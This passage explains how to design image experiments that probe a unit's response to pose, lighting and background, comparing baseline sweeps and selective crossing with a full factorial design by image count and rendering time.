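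The next step is to cross the factors whose curves differ between baselines. An interaction always involves at least two factors, so if only one factor's curves differ, the most likely explanation is that the experiment had too few baselines.

Finally, the experimenter can use the crossed table and the remaining curves to predict the responses to some random scenes. Comparing these predictions with the actual responses can reveal an interaction that the sweeps missed.

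Here is the number of images per object for pose, lighting and background, with five baselines, if pose and lighting turn out to interact and background does not:

| Stage | 10 levels of each factor | 72 poses, 200 lamp positions, 50 backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps from five baselines | 5 × 28 = 140 | 5 × 320 = 1,600 |
| Comparing the curves | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing pose with lighting | 100 | 14,400 |
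| Random scenes as a check | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 340 | 16,100 |
| Full factorial | 1,000 | 720,000 |

With ten levels per factor, the saving is hardly worth the trouble. If a unit responds only to one pose in ten under one light in ten, sweeps from five random baselines have a 35% chance of missing the response. Twenty baselines would cut that chance to 1.5%, but they take 560 images, and at that point it makes more sense to render all 1,000.

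Rendering time can be a problem for the finer grid. If a realistic picture takes a second to render, 16,100 images of one object take four and a half hours, and 720,000 take more than eight days. If the results for background also disagree, the experimenter can cross all three factors at coarser levels. For example, 12 poses, 20 lamp positions and 10 backgrounds make 2,400 images.

None of these images tests whether the unit responds to pose or to the width of the outline. Rendering the 72 poses again, all scaled to the same width, would test this and add 72 images.
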